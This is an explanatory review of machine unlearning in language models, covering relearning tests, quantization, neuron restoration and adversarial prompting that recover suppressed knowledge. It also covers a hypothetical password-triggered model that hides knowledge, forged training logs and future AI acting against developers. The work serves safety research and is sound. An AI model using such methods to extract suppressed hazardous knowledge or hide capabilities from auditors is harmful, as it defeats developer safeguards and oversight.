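A model's ordinary answers do not show whether a fact is gone from its weights, so researchers have looked for other tests. The most informative so far comes from Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then asked about others that nobody could work out from the first group. For facts from pretraining, accuracy on the second group returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same training.

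### A definition of removal

Deeb and Roger explain removal with the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Suppose it had been 1949, and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning removes the fact, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from the chance differences between any two training runs. In symbols,

I(U(θ), *Y*) = 0

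Here *Y* is the right answer, θ stands for the trained weights and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose both years seem equally likely beforehand, and an attacker who inspects the weights picks the right one with probability *q*, whichever it is. The attacker's guess then carries this much information about the answer:

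1 + *q* × log₂ *q* + (1 − *q*) × log₂(1 − *q*) bits

This is 0 bits at *q* = 0.5, about 0.53 bits at 0.9 and 1 bit at 1. The definition makes sense only for facts that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone with a rough sense of history can rule out the year 1348.

Gradient ascent can fail this standard by lowering the probability of the right answer too far. It trains on the sentence with the right year to make "1948" less likely. If 1948 becomes less likely than 1947 or 1949, its low probability reveals the answer. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) makes a similar point about a model that has learned the opposite of every Harry Potter fact. An attacker who noticed the pattern could recover the facts by reversing the answers.

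### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn a whole set of facts and divided the set at random into five groups of 157 questions. They then trained the unlearned model on four of the groups and measured its accuracy on the fifth. They used four sets:

| Dataset | Facts to forget | Where the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | The years of major 20th-century events | Pretraining |
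| MMLU | General-knowledge questions, divided by subject so that the groups share little | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP questions, without those that test skills or repeat a fact | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years for randomly generated names | Fine-tuning |

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU (which scrambles activations), and training the model on a statement of every wrong answer to each question. The researchers used plain sentences to unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model, because unlearning should affect a fact regardless of how it is phrased.

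The facts have to be independent of each other because retraining can teach the model information it no longer had. Earlier relearning tests, such as the one Golatkar and colleagues ran on images, measured how quickly forgotten material came back. Without a model retrained without that material for comparison, we can't tell what speed would suggest that the information survived. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) cites a finding by Lo and colleagues that a model can quickly relearn a concept even after researchers disable the neurons that represent it, by repurposing neurons with similar meanings. Fast relearning is therefore weak evidence that the original information survived.

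Independent facts avoid this problem. Imagine that a model's score for a right answer is the strength of the stored fact minus a suppressing effect that all the forgotten facts share. Retraining on some facts weakens the shared suppression from 8 to 1. These are the scores for a fact that was not in the retraining data:

| Condition of the fact | Stored strength | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
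|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 6 | 6 − 8 = −2 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 − 8 = −8 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The hidden fact comes back without anyone teaching it. The removed fact does not, because one person's birth year says nothing about another's.

### How much came back

Deeb and Roger summarise each result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

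Both accuracies are measured on the facts left out of retraining. The rate was above 88% for all three methods on all three sets of pretrained facts, among runs that lowered the model's accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. The same test also restored most of the lost accuracy in the Zephyr-7B model that the WMDP researchers had published after applying RMU.

The percentage slightly overstates how much knowledge the attack recovered, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6% after the attack. On questions with four options, a model that knew nothing would score about 25%, which would count as a recovery rate of 36%. Subtracting that 25% from both scores lowers the recovery rate in this example to 81%, which is still most of the knowledge.

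Stronger unlearning did not remove much more of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger lowered the weight on the retain term in RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, but retraining still brought accuracy on the forgotten years back to a high level. Unlearning can therefore destroy a model's usefulness and still leave the unwanted facts in its weights.

The invented birthdays were an exception. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers were below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would give a rate not far below 35%, so these two methods may have removed most of the information. Roger overlooks this result when he writes in his summary that no technique came close to halving the accuracy on any dataset. He and Deeb suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are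 easier to reverse. Later experiments with images by Chew and colleagues also suggested this.

### Can the test be wrong?

To check whether retraining itself could teach the missing facts, Deeb and Roger applied it to a model that had never seen the birthdays. The model's best accuracy was 31.2%, slightly above guessing.

To see whether the test could detect facts known to be hidden, they taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy. They then froze those layers and applied gradient difference to the second half, with other people's birthdays as the retain set. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to forget and 82% on those to keep. The first half had not changed, so it must still have held the information. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%.

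That experiment also addressed the concern that retraining might not recover facts a model suppresses one by one. A model could suppress birthdays in general, or it could suppress particular people's birthdays individually. Retraining on a few people should undo general suppression more easily. The retain set in this experiment pushed the model towards individual suppression, and the test still worked. Deeb and Roger expect that it could fail if each fact were suppressed in a separate part of the network. In that case, a low recovery rate would not show that the knowledge was gone, though a high rate is hard to explain without hidden knowledge.

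A commenter on Roger's post raised the opposite worry, that the test is too conservative. Removing all information about Harry Potter from a model might leave a hole in the shape of Harry Potter, which a little related text could be enough to fill. Roger replied that such a hole would give him no confidence, because someone misusing the model could exploit it too. The objection is stronger for a fictional world, whose parts fit together, than for unrelated dates. If an attacker can use a hole to recover the fact that the World Health Organization began in 1948, the information is still in the weights by the definition above.

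*CIR* calls the result definitive proof that the facts were not removed, which is slightly too strong for the pretrained datasets. Deeb and Roger had no model that lacked those facts, so they could not rule out every link between the groups. With so few questions, each accuracy is also uncertain by up to about 5.5 percentage points. But the effect of shared hints or chance would have to be very large to account for the recovery they found.

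The test is hard to apply to skills. A developer who wants a model to forget how to write Python cannot divide that ability into independent pieces, because practice with one part of the language helps with the others. Roger thinks removing the facts behind a skill, such as the rules of Python's syntax, could often remove the skill too, but the experiments did not test this.

### Recovery by rounding

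Further training on harmless public text only loosely related to the forgotten material can also bring that material back, although the text may supply part of the answer. Quantization adds no new information, because it only stores each weight with less precision to save memory. A 4-bit format, for example, rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 values within its scale.

Suppose quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. If the weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, a shift of 0.02 crosses a rounding boundary for about one weight in five. Those weights move by a full 0.1, and the rest end up with the same values they would have had without unlearning.

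*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), cited by Lee and colleagues, reports that forgotten knowledge can return after 4-bit quantization. Low learning rates and strong retain terms protect the model from damage by keeping weight changes small, but this may make the changes easier for quantization to round away.

Quantization rounds a model's weights without using any text or training, so any knowledge that returns must already have been in the weights. It also happens without an attacker, because people quantize models to run them on laptops and companies do it to lower costs.

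### Looking inside the model

Another way to find hidden knowledge is to examine the model's parameters directly. Hong and colleagues (2024) looked there for traces of the forgotten knowledge, and Deeb and Roger cite this work among their evidence that current methods are weak. Roger advises caution about judging unlearning this way, especially when a method has been designed to do well on the same measurement. He has more confidence in ordinary training to expose any knowledge that remains.

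The largest internal comparison of unlearned models came in November 2026 from Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows programme. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), they examined 23 publicly available unlearned models using the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. The models seemed to have forgotten, since their accuracy on the standard score had dropped towards chance while their general performance had held up.

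Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities of the answers' full text instead of the letters A to D. A model that favours the letter C on every question can still give the text of the right answer the highest probability. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer's text was the most probable on most of the questions the original model had answered correctly.

That count shows the standard score missed something, but it does not measure how much each model still knew. A model that never learned the subject can also rank the right answer first if that answer sounds more plausible than the others. The study did not assess whether any of the models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and it did not cover Anthropic's commercial systems.

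### Two ways of hiding an answer

Shone and Dunlap found two mechanisms. The methods with the best standard scores behave like a backdoor, a hidden change that stays inactive until a particular kind of input triggers it. Certain neurons become 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text than they were before unlearning, while their activity stays low on other text. The extra activity adds noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer but leaves the knowledge in place.

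Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, appear to compute the answer in their middle layers and suppress it near the final layer. Unlearning also damages how these models handle text unrelated to cybersecurity. This is consistent with the collapse that gradient ascent and NPO caused in earlier experiments, and it suggests that much of that damage came from suppressing knowledge rather than removing it.

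A signal in the middle layers is not enough evidence on its own, as with Lynch and colleagues' probes, so Shone and Dunlap also changed the network and checked its answers. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons to their original state brought back lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. Inc. Russia reports that the group was a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000 and that the recovery was partial.

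The few dozen restored neurons seem much more likely to have been blocking the answers than storing them, because they make up only about one in ten thousand of the model's neurons. Restoring them does put back something from the original model, so the knowledge could have returned with them.

The noise mechanism matches an earlier analysis of RMU. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* attributes part of the method's effect to the large amount of junk it adds to the activations passed between layers. Removing the junk restored only some of the knowledge, so RMU also has a deeper effect that keeps the rest inaccessible. The analysis does not establish whether the remaining knowledge is gone or better hidden.

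Shankar and colleagues describe research in which words from the forget set acted as backdoor triggers, lowering the quality of the answer when they appeared in an otherwise harmless question. Adding random noise during training on the retain set reduced the problem and kept the forgetting intact.

Shone and Dunlap suspect that a method that truly erased dangerous knowledge might do badly on current tests, because the erasure would also damage the model's knowledge of related subjects. Methods that hide the dangerous knowledge without this damage would then score better. They suggest instead separating dangerous knowledge from the rest during training. Their results concern particular models and methods, and do not prove that complete removal is impossible.

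### Recovery by asking

The tests so far required access to the weights. Most people who use a chatbot can only type, so it matters whether prompts alone can recover forgotten material. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues tested this on TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a collaboration between the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft. Microsoft Research presented the results in a November 2026 blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

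The researchers made the model forget two invented authors, then used a second language model to write prompts that might draw out the 40 forgotten answers. The prompts came in eight styles, such as role-play, claims of authority and hypothetical questions, and the second model revised those that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the true answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

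| Model | Forget quality | Replies counted as leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

AltPO combines a penalty on the forgotten answers with training on plausible alternatives. All four methods easily passed TOFU's forget quality test, which measures similarity to a retrained model, but they barely changed the share of leaks.

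The leak rates probably overstate how much knowledge the models retained. They lack a comparison with a retrained model, which would show how often the judge counts a good guess as a leak. In the paper's main example, the SimNPO model was asked where the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born and correctly answered Kuwait City, Kuwait. But a model that had never heard of him could guess that from his surname.

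A small manual check also found errors in the judge's decisions. One person graded ten replies without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with it on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but false answer as a leak, and in the third it had narrowly missed a real leak. With a threshold as low as 0.2, a fluent sentence in the right style may sometimes be enough to count as a leak.

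Guessing may not explain all the leaks, though. An easily guessed answer should leak whichever method the developer used, but the judge's scores for the same question and style of prompt were only weakly correlated across methods (coefficients between −0.02 and 0.29). The study is good evidence that forget quality on 40 questions is an unreliable guide to what a model will reveal, but much weaker evidence that three quarters of the knowledge remained.

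Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages and asked them without any special prompting. Only 2.95% of the replies counted as leaks, with a rate of 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. This is weak evidence that leaks were rare, because the test counted words that the reply shared with the reference answer. If the model answered in Arabic and the reference was in English, even a correct reply would have scored near zero.

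A user can also recover forgotten text by asking the same question repeatedly. Many evaluations take only the single most probable reply, whereas chatbots usually sample their replies at random. If one reply reveals a fact with probability *p*, and the replies are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* replies reveals it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In the earlier gradient ascent example, the probability of "14" after "Ilse Varnholt lives at" fell from 90% to 7%. The most probable reply no longer begins with the house number, but ten random replies have a 52% chance of including one that does, and fifty have a 97% chance. *Leak@k*, a paper that measures forgetting by sampling several replies and checking whether any reveals the answer, reports that almost all existing methods fail when the model samples its replies normally. A retrained model would also occasionally produce the right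 number by chance, so a fair test has to compare the two models' rates.

### Making forgetting harder to undo

If a small change to the weights can undo unlearning, a developer can train the model to withstand small changes. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, does this by lowering the worst loss in a neighbourhood of the current weights instead of the loss at a single point:

minimise over θ: (largest forget loss at θ + δ, for any δ no longer than ρ) + λ × retain term

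Here δ is a change in the weights and ρ is the size of the neighbourhood. The forget loss can be NPO's.

Suppose one set of weights has a forget loss of 0.1, but a small change to the weights can raise it to 2. Another set has a forget loss of 0.3, and a change of the same size raises it only to 0.5. Ordinary NPO selects the first set because its loss is lower. NPO with SAM selects the second set, and a short relearning run makes less progress from there.

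Shankar and colleagues report that NPO with SAM matched the robustness of TAR and ran much faster. TAR is slow because it uses meta-learning, in which the developer trains the model against simulated attempts to undo the safeguard. They also report that the smoother loss gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

Matching TAR is a modest achievement. Deeb and Roger note that TAR fails against a common form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a few parameters. They also tested RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text to make fine-tuning harder. After a wide enough search over training settings, fine-tuning the RepNoise model recovered as much accuracy as fine-tuning the original model. SAM likewise protects only against weight changes within its chosen neighbourhood, and an attacker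 with more data can move the weights further.

A model can also resist retraining without having lost the information. Roger describes a model that seems to have forgotten something but recalls it when the prompt contains a secret password. If its developer also made it resist fine-tuning, the model would pass his own test for removal, although anyone with the password could still get the information. He expects such resistance to fail against an attacker with full access and reasonable resources. If he is right, the test remains useful, but such defences will mostly delay recovery.

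Roger's preferred approaches aim to remove the information. One is to teach the model so many convincing false facts about a subject that neither the model nor an attacker can tell which are true. The simplest version, training on all the wrong answers, was among the three methods that failed on pretrained facts. Its obvious flaw is that the right answer is the only option the developer leaves out. A better version would have to make true and false statements equally common, and it could mislead ordinary users. Roger also hopes researchers will learn enough about how training stores a fact to reverse the process, but he has no specific method in mind.

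### When hiding is enough

Deeb and Roger acknowledge that removal may be more than safety requires. A model could in principle resist every jailbreak even if its weights still contained the dangerous facts. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, users cannot retrain the model, restore its neurons or round its weights. They can only send prompts, and the company can limit how many.

It is hard to show that no prompt can recover the knowledge, because a failed attack does not rule out a better one. Deeb and Roger point out that RMU withstood many automated attacks before people got past it with handwritten prompts. Removing a fact has a practical advantage over hiding it, because the developer does not have to anticipate every way of asking for it. Shankar and colleagues cite research that found current unlearning no more robust to such prompts than ordinary safety training, which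 teaches a model to refuse.

Even if a company keeps the weights private, it could bring back what unlearning had suppressed by training the model further after release or by quantizing it to save money, and developers often do both. Some also let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, which gives outsiders part of the access that keeping the weights private is supposed to prevent.

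Another reason Roger wants knowledge removed is that future AI systems might act against their developers, and such a system could use hidden knowledge without being asked for it. Removing what it knows about virology, or about the people who run the laboratory, would make it easier to control. He does not expect this to work for systems capable enough to rediscover the missing knowledge themselves.

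Ilse Varnholt's address calls for less caution than information about a pathogen. A company that keeps its model private could reasonably settle for suppression, provided it samples many replies to many differently worded questions and repeats the test after every change to the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain or quantize their own copy, and the company cannot recall those copies.

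## Can developers control exactly what is forgotten?

Unlearning has to act on the right knowledge, whether it removes that knowledge or only hides it. Developers can choose the forget set, retain set, loss weights, learning rate and number of steps, but none of these directly specifies the fact or ability the model should lose.

### Where a dangerous subject ends

A forget set is a sample of text, but the target is usually a fact or ability that the model also learned from other text. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget a dangerous technique in virology and puts ten papers about it in the forget set. Most sentences in those papers concern immunology, statistics and ordinary laboratory practice, which vaccine researchers also need. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of every sentence in the papers. If the developer limits the forget set to the paragraphs about the technique, the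 model may still know it from a review article or be able to work it out.

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that unlearning is much harder for safety than for privacy. The effect of particular training examples is easiest to remove, because the developer knows which examples they are. General knowledge spread over many documents is harder to remove, and knowledge whose danger depends on who is using it is harder still. Capabilities that combine several basic skills are the hardest to remove, since no single training example corresponds to them.

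A description of a software vulnerability helps attackers exploit it and engineers repair it, so both lose that help when a model unlearns the description. A model that no longer recognises the vulnerability might also write it into new code. Attackers may still be able to get the exploit from the model if it can work it out from basic programming concepts, which no developer would want to delete.

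Barez and colleagues rely on examples and earlier research rather than new experiments, so they do not show how often models reconstruct removed knowledge. The risk probably depends on what was removed. A model may work out a procedure that follows from basic principles, but it cannot derive an arbitrary measured value from general biology.

Developers can best respond by using unlearning where the boundary between what to forget and what to keep is clear. Barez and colleagues consider deleting identifiable personal data its most viable use. Ilse Varnholt's address fits because no useful ability depends on it. For dual-use subjects, Barez and colleagues discuss giving different users different access, which removable modules might make possible. They also suggest refining the target over several rounds as developers discover new routes to the harmful capability. If each round starts from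 the previous round's model, the damage can build up, as it did with repeated requests in MUSE. Starting again from the original weights avoids this, but every run then has to cover the whole forget set.

### Forgetting that spreads too far or not far enough

Even with a clear target, forgetting can spread to other text. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, studied this in a translation model with 220 million weights, trained on pairs of English and German sentences. They applied gradient ascent to 512 pairs that the model had seen 100 times each. The model also began to forget similar pairs outside this forget set that it had seen only once. Ascent had little effect on similar pairs that were not in the training data. The model was therefore losing what it had memorised about related examples, rather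 than getting worse at all similar sentences.

Forgetting can also fail to reach the same fact in another language. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, tested this with cTOFU, a version of TOFU in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese. It also includes Hindi and Chinese written in Latin letters. They made models forget 10% of the invented authors in one language, then measured forget quality in the others. A value above 0.1 counted as a pass. These are the results for Llama 3, which they did not test in Chinese:

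| Language of the test | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.002 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.00004 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.0000009 |
| Hindi | 0.040 | 0.154 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.090 |

Unlearning in English passed all the tests except those in Hindi script, while unlearning in Hindi passed only those in Hindi script. A developer who tested only in the language used for unlearning would have reported success in both cases.

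The pass mark makes some of these differences look larger than they are. Forget quality depends on *D*, the largest gap between the unlearned and retrained models' truth ratios. By the approximate formula given earlier, with 400 questions, unlearning in English reduced *D* in Hindi from about 0.31 to 0.10, so most of the effect carried over. In Latin-letter Hindi, which passed, *D* ended at about 0.08. Unlearning in Hindi carried over less well to Italian, where *D* fell from 0.31 to 0.19.

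Unlearning in English also hurt the model's general performance more in Hindi than in English. Its utility score fell from 0.41 to 0.28 in Hindi and from 0.62 to 0.60 in English, even though the model forgot less of the targeted material in Hindi.

These results come from a method called UNLEARN, which trains small matrices to represent the target knowledge and subtracts them from the model's weights. Lizzo and Heck compared it with gradient ascent and NPO only in English, where gradient ascent reduced utility to zero and NPO missed the pass mark. The figures may not therefore apply to those methods, or to facts from pretraining.

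Lizzo and Heck also found a possible remedy. The matrices for different languages overlapped substantially, and subtracting the shared part made the model forget in all the languages. Subtracting the part specific to one language mainly affected that language. A simpler option would be to add translations to the forget set, though developers would have to choose which languages to include.

### Why one stopping point does not suit all text

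After choosing the forget set, the developer has to decide how long to train. The right length depends partly on how much the gradients of the passages in the set overlap, because each ascent step follows the average gradient of a batch.

If all 32 passages in a batch had the same gradient, each step would have its full effect on every passage. If the gradients were equally long but perpendicular, each step would have only 1/32 of that effect on each passage, and forgetting would take about 32 times as many steps. Real forget sets fall between these extremes.

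Baluta and colleagues compared two kinds of forget set, each with 512 examples. The in-distribution set held ordinary sentence pairs like the rest of the training data, while the out-of-distribution set held random strings of ten letters and digits. One pass over either set took 16 steps with batches of 32. They used no retain term.

They measured forgetting by comparing the loss on a forgotten example *x* with the losses on unseen examples *r* of the same kind:

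*g* = average of loss(*x*) / (loss(*x*) + loss(*r*))

exposure = log₂ (*g* for the reference) − log₂ (*g* for the unlearned model)

The reference model is trained without any of the forget sets. Suppose the unseen strings all have a loss of 60, and the unlearned model gives a forgotten string a loss of 20. Then *g* is 20/80, or 0.25. The reference model gives both kinds of string the same loss, so its *g* is 0.5 and the exposure is 1. The target is zero, and a negative value means unlearning has gone too far.

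After one pass of 16 steps on the random strings, translation quality had hardly changed, but the average exposure had not fallen below 1. On ordinary sentences, the same number of steps reduced exposure to its minimum, and translation quality dropped quickly. One pass was therefore too little for the random strings and too much for the sentences. Repetition also mattered, since examples the model had seen more often generally started with higher exposure. The effect of difficulty is less clear. The paper says in one place that harder examples cause more damage, but its results show a slightly better balance between forgetting and damage for them.

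Even the same forget set can require different settings in different models. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on four datasets in turn: general instructions, TOFU's invented authors, mathematics, and examples of declining unsafe requests. They varied only the position of the last dataset, then made the models unlearn it. The table gives the fall in the average log-probability of the forgotten answers for Llama 3.1 8B after one pass:

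| Position of the forgotten dataset | Ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Second | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Third | 8.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Fourth | 2.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The same run of gradient ascent had about five times as much effect on material learned first as on material learned last. Yu and colleagues found that, across five models and three methods, unlearning was slowest for the most recently learned material in all but one case. Chew and colleagues, by contrast, found that knowledge from fine-tuning disappeared faster than knowledge from pretraining. The results are compatible because Yu and colleagues compared only stages of fine-tuning.

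Changing the learning rate does not solve the problem. A lower rate slows both forgetting and damage, and Yu and colleagues found that the order of training still mattered at other rates. The best retain weight depends on the text being forgotten. Random strings share little with ordinary text, so forgetting them requires less retain weight than forgetting ordinary sentences. But a strong retain term can prevent the model from forgetting.

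A developer can instead stop when a measurement reaches its target. For truly random strings, the target is known without a retrained model, because a model that never saw them can predict them no better than other random strings. For ordinary text, Baluta and colleagues propose *relative exposure*, which replaces the reference model with the original model's predictions on similar unseen text. This improves on the stopping rule of Jang and colleagues, which used one average for all unseen text. In Baluta and colleagues' experiments, relative exposure tracked unlearning about as well as the version with a reference model. They also found that stopping early brought the losses on ordinary sentences closer to the reference model's. Both findings come from one small translation model, and the developer still has to find text that is similar enough.

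### What an auditor can check

If the company tells Varnholt that it has deleted the newspaper profile from its model, an auditor might ask for a log showing that training without the profile produces the current weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show how a company could produce such a log without changing the model.

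Training usually averages the gradients over a batch, and different batches can have the same average. In the model with one weight, a batch of 2 and 10 and a batch of 4 and 8 both have a mean of 6, so they move the weight by the same amount. A company that trained on 2 and 10 can therefore write 4 and 8 in its log. If an auditor repeats the step from the log, the result will match the recorded weight even though the log omits the 10.

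Thudi and colleagues call this substitution *forging*. For each recorded step in training a deep network, the company can draw many batches from the remaining data and pick the one that best reproduces that step. The match need not be perfect, because an auditor has to allow for small rounding differences between computers. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company cannot prove it did not use certain data by showing either the final weights or the sequence of weights during training. Unlearning would then be well defined only as a procedure, and an auditor would have to check that the company had carried it out.

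This argument assumes that the company has the full log and can freely choose which examples went into each batch. An auditor could make forging harder by fixing the random selection of batches in advance. Thudi and colleagues leave such restrictions to later work and recommend verifiable computation, in which a computer produces a proof that it ran a given program correctly.

Their result concerns proof that data was not used, which is only part of what Varnholt wants. A perfect record of the procedure will not help her if the model still gives her address. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes another check, which replaces the retrained model with a condition of statistical independence that an auditor can test on the model's outputs. Together with a limit on lost usefulness, this condition implies approximate unlearning in the usual sense. The auditor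 would still have to choose which outputs to test, and the cTOFU results show how much that choice can matter.

### When the order of training matters

Yu and colleagues say an unlearned model has *retrain equivalence* when its predictions are practically the same as a retrained model's. They prove that gradient ascent on the forget set alone cannot guarantee this for models trained in stages.

Suppose two models trained on the same data in different orders end with weights of 6 and 6.1. With a step size of ¼, each gradient ascent step to forget the number 10 multiplies the gap between them by 1.25. After 10 steps the gap is about 0.9. After 20 it is about 8.7, so the two cannot both be close to a retrained model with a weight of 5. In the general case, the two models' predictions also move apart exponentially.

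The theorem covers linear regression with more weights than the data can determine, where each training stage includes a penalty for moving away from the previous stage's weights. It assumes a single retrained model as the target, although retraining in a different order could give a different result. Allowing each model its own target would make the problem easier for short runs but not for long ones, because the gap between the unlearned models keeps growing while the gap between the targets stays fixed.

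The theorem does not cover NPO, SimNPO or language models, so the evidence for those is experimental. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on a mathematics test differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues taught Llama 3.2 3B two wordings of the same answer and used gradient ascent on one of them. The model forgot only that wording in four of six training orders and forgot both in the other two. Yu and colleagues did not train models without the forget set for comparison, so these experiments show that results vary with training order but not which result is closest to retraining.

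The theorem does not apply to methods that use retain data or take the training history into account, and most recent methods include a retain term. But for a large model, the retain set is usually a tiny sample of the remaining data, and the amount of retain data needed may grow with the variety of the remaining data.

### What the model and the forget set cannot reveal

Some unlearning is impossible because the model no longer contains the information needed to do it. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. These methods can work, as the earlier example of the mean showed.

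If the model stores the median instead, this fails:

| Training data | Median before | Median after deleting 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 6, 7, 10 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2, 3, 6, 9, 10 | 6 | 4.5 |

In both cases, the unlearning method receives a model with the value 6 and a request to delete 10, and these inputs don't determine which answer is right. Adding randomness does not help much. If 100 datasets produce the same model but retraining after the deletion would produce 100 widely separated models, then for at least one dataset the method has at most a 1% chance of coming close to the right retrained model.

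Radić and colleagues use this idea to derive lower limits on the error of any such method. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, no useful method of this kind can guarantee a fixed level of accuracy for every dataset, even when only one example must be forgotten.

They also calculate how much extra information a model would have to store. One of their simplest learners is trained on numbers labelled positive or negative and keeps only the smallest positive one. In their construction, with 1,000 training examples and 1,024,000 possible values, that number carries 10 bits of information about the data. To support nearly exact deletion of up to 100 examples, the model would need roughly 1,000 bits. Ordinary training discards the extra information because the model does not need it to make predictions.

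These limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every dataset and every request up to a given size, and to methods that must leave a model nearly unchanged when there is nothing to delete. A particular request may be easy even when a general guarantee is impossible. The developer can also keep some of the training data or store extra information during training, which Guo and colleagues' Newton step and Graves and colleagues' log rely on in different ways.

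Radić and colleagues studied simple learners and did not settle whether their findings apply to large language models. These models memorise a lot of their training data, so they may contain some of the missing information. Nobody yet knows whether an unlearning method could find and use it.

### Deleting one record can expose another

Even perfect unlearning can harm people who did not ask for their data to be removed. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) showed this with image classifiers retrained from scratch. The researchers used an attack that guesses whether a given image was in a model's training data. They ran it on 200,000 models to find the 5,000 most exposed of 50,000 training images, then removed those images and trained new models on the rest.

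Carlini and colleagues set the attack to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 images that were not in the training data. It identified 1.5% of the original training images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that would remain after the most exposed images were deleted. Deleting those images raised the share identified among the 45,000 to 0.6%. The researchers compare this to peeling an onion, because removing one layer of unusual examples exposes the next.

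They ruled out duplicate images and chance variation in the attack as explanations. They also ruled out the smaller dataset, because removing 5,000 random images did not have this effect. The effect was also quite local. For ten of the images that became most exposed, removing 25 carefully chosen neighbours had more than half the effect of removing all 5,000. An unusual photograph of a bird, for example, may stand out less when the training data contains a few others like it.

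An attacker could exploit this by asking a company to delete records that help conceal a particular person's data. The attack would be difficult because the attacker would need the right to make those requests and some idea of which records matter. The more ordinary risk is that a privacy test goes out of date, because a record that looks safe today may be exposed after other people have theirs deleted. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend repeating such tests whenever the training data changes.

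These experiments used small image classifiers. The effect may differ in size in language models, where it would also be harder to measure. Barez and colleagues describe effective attacks of this kind on large language models as an unsolved problem, so a company might not notice that deleting one person's data had exposed someone else's.
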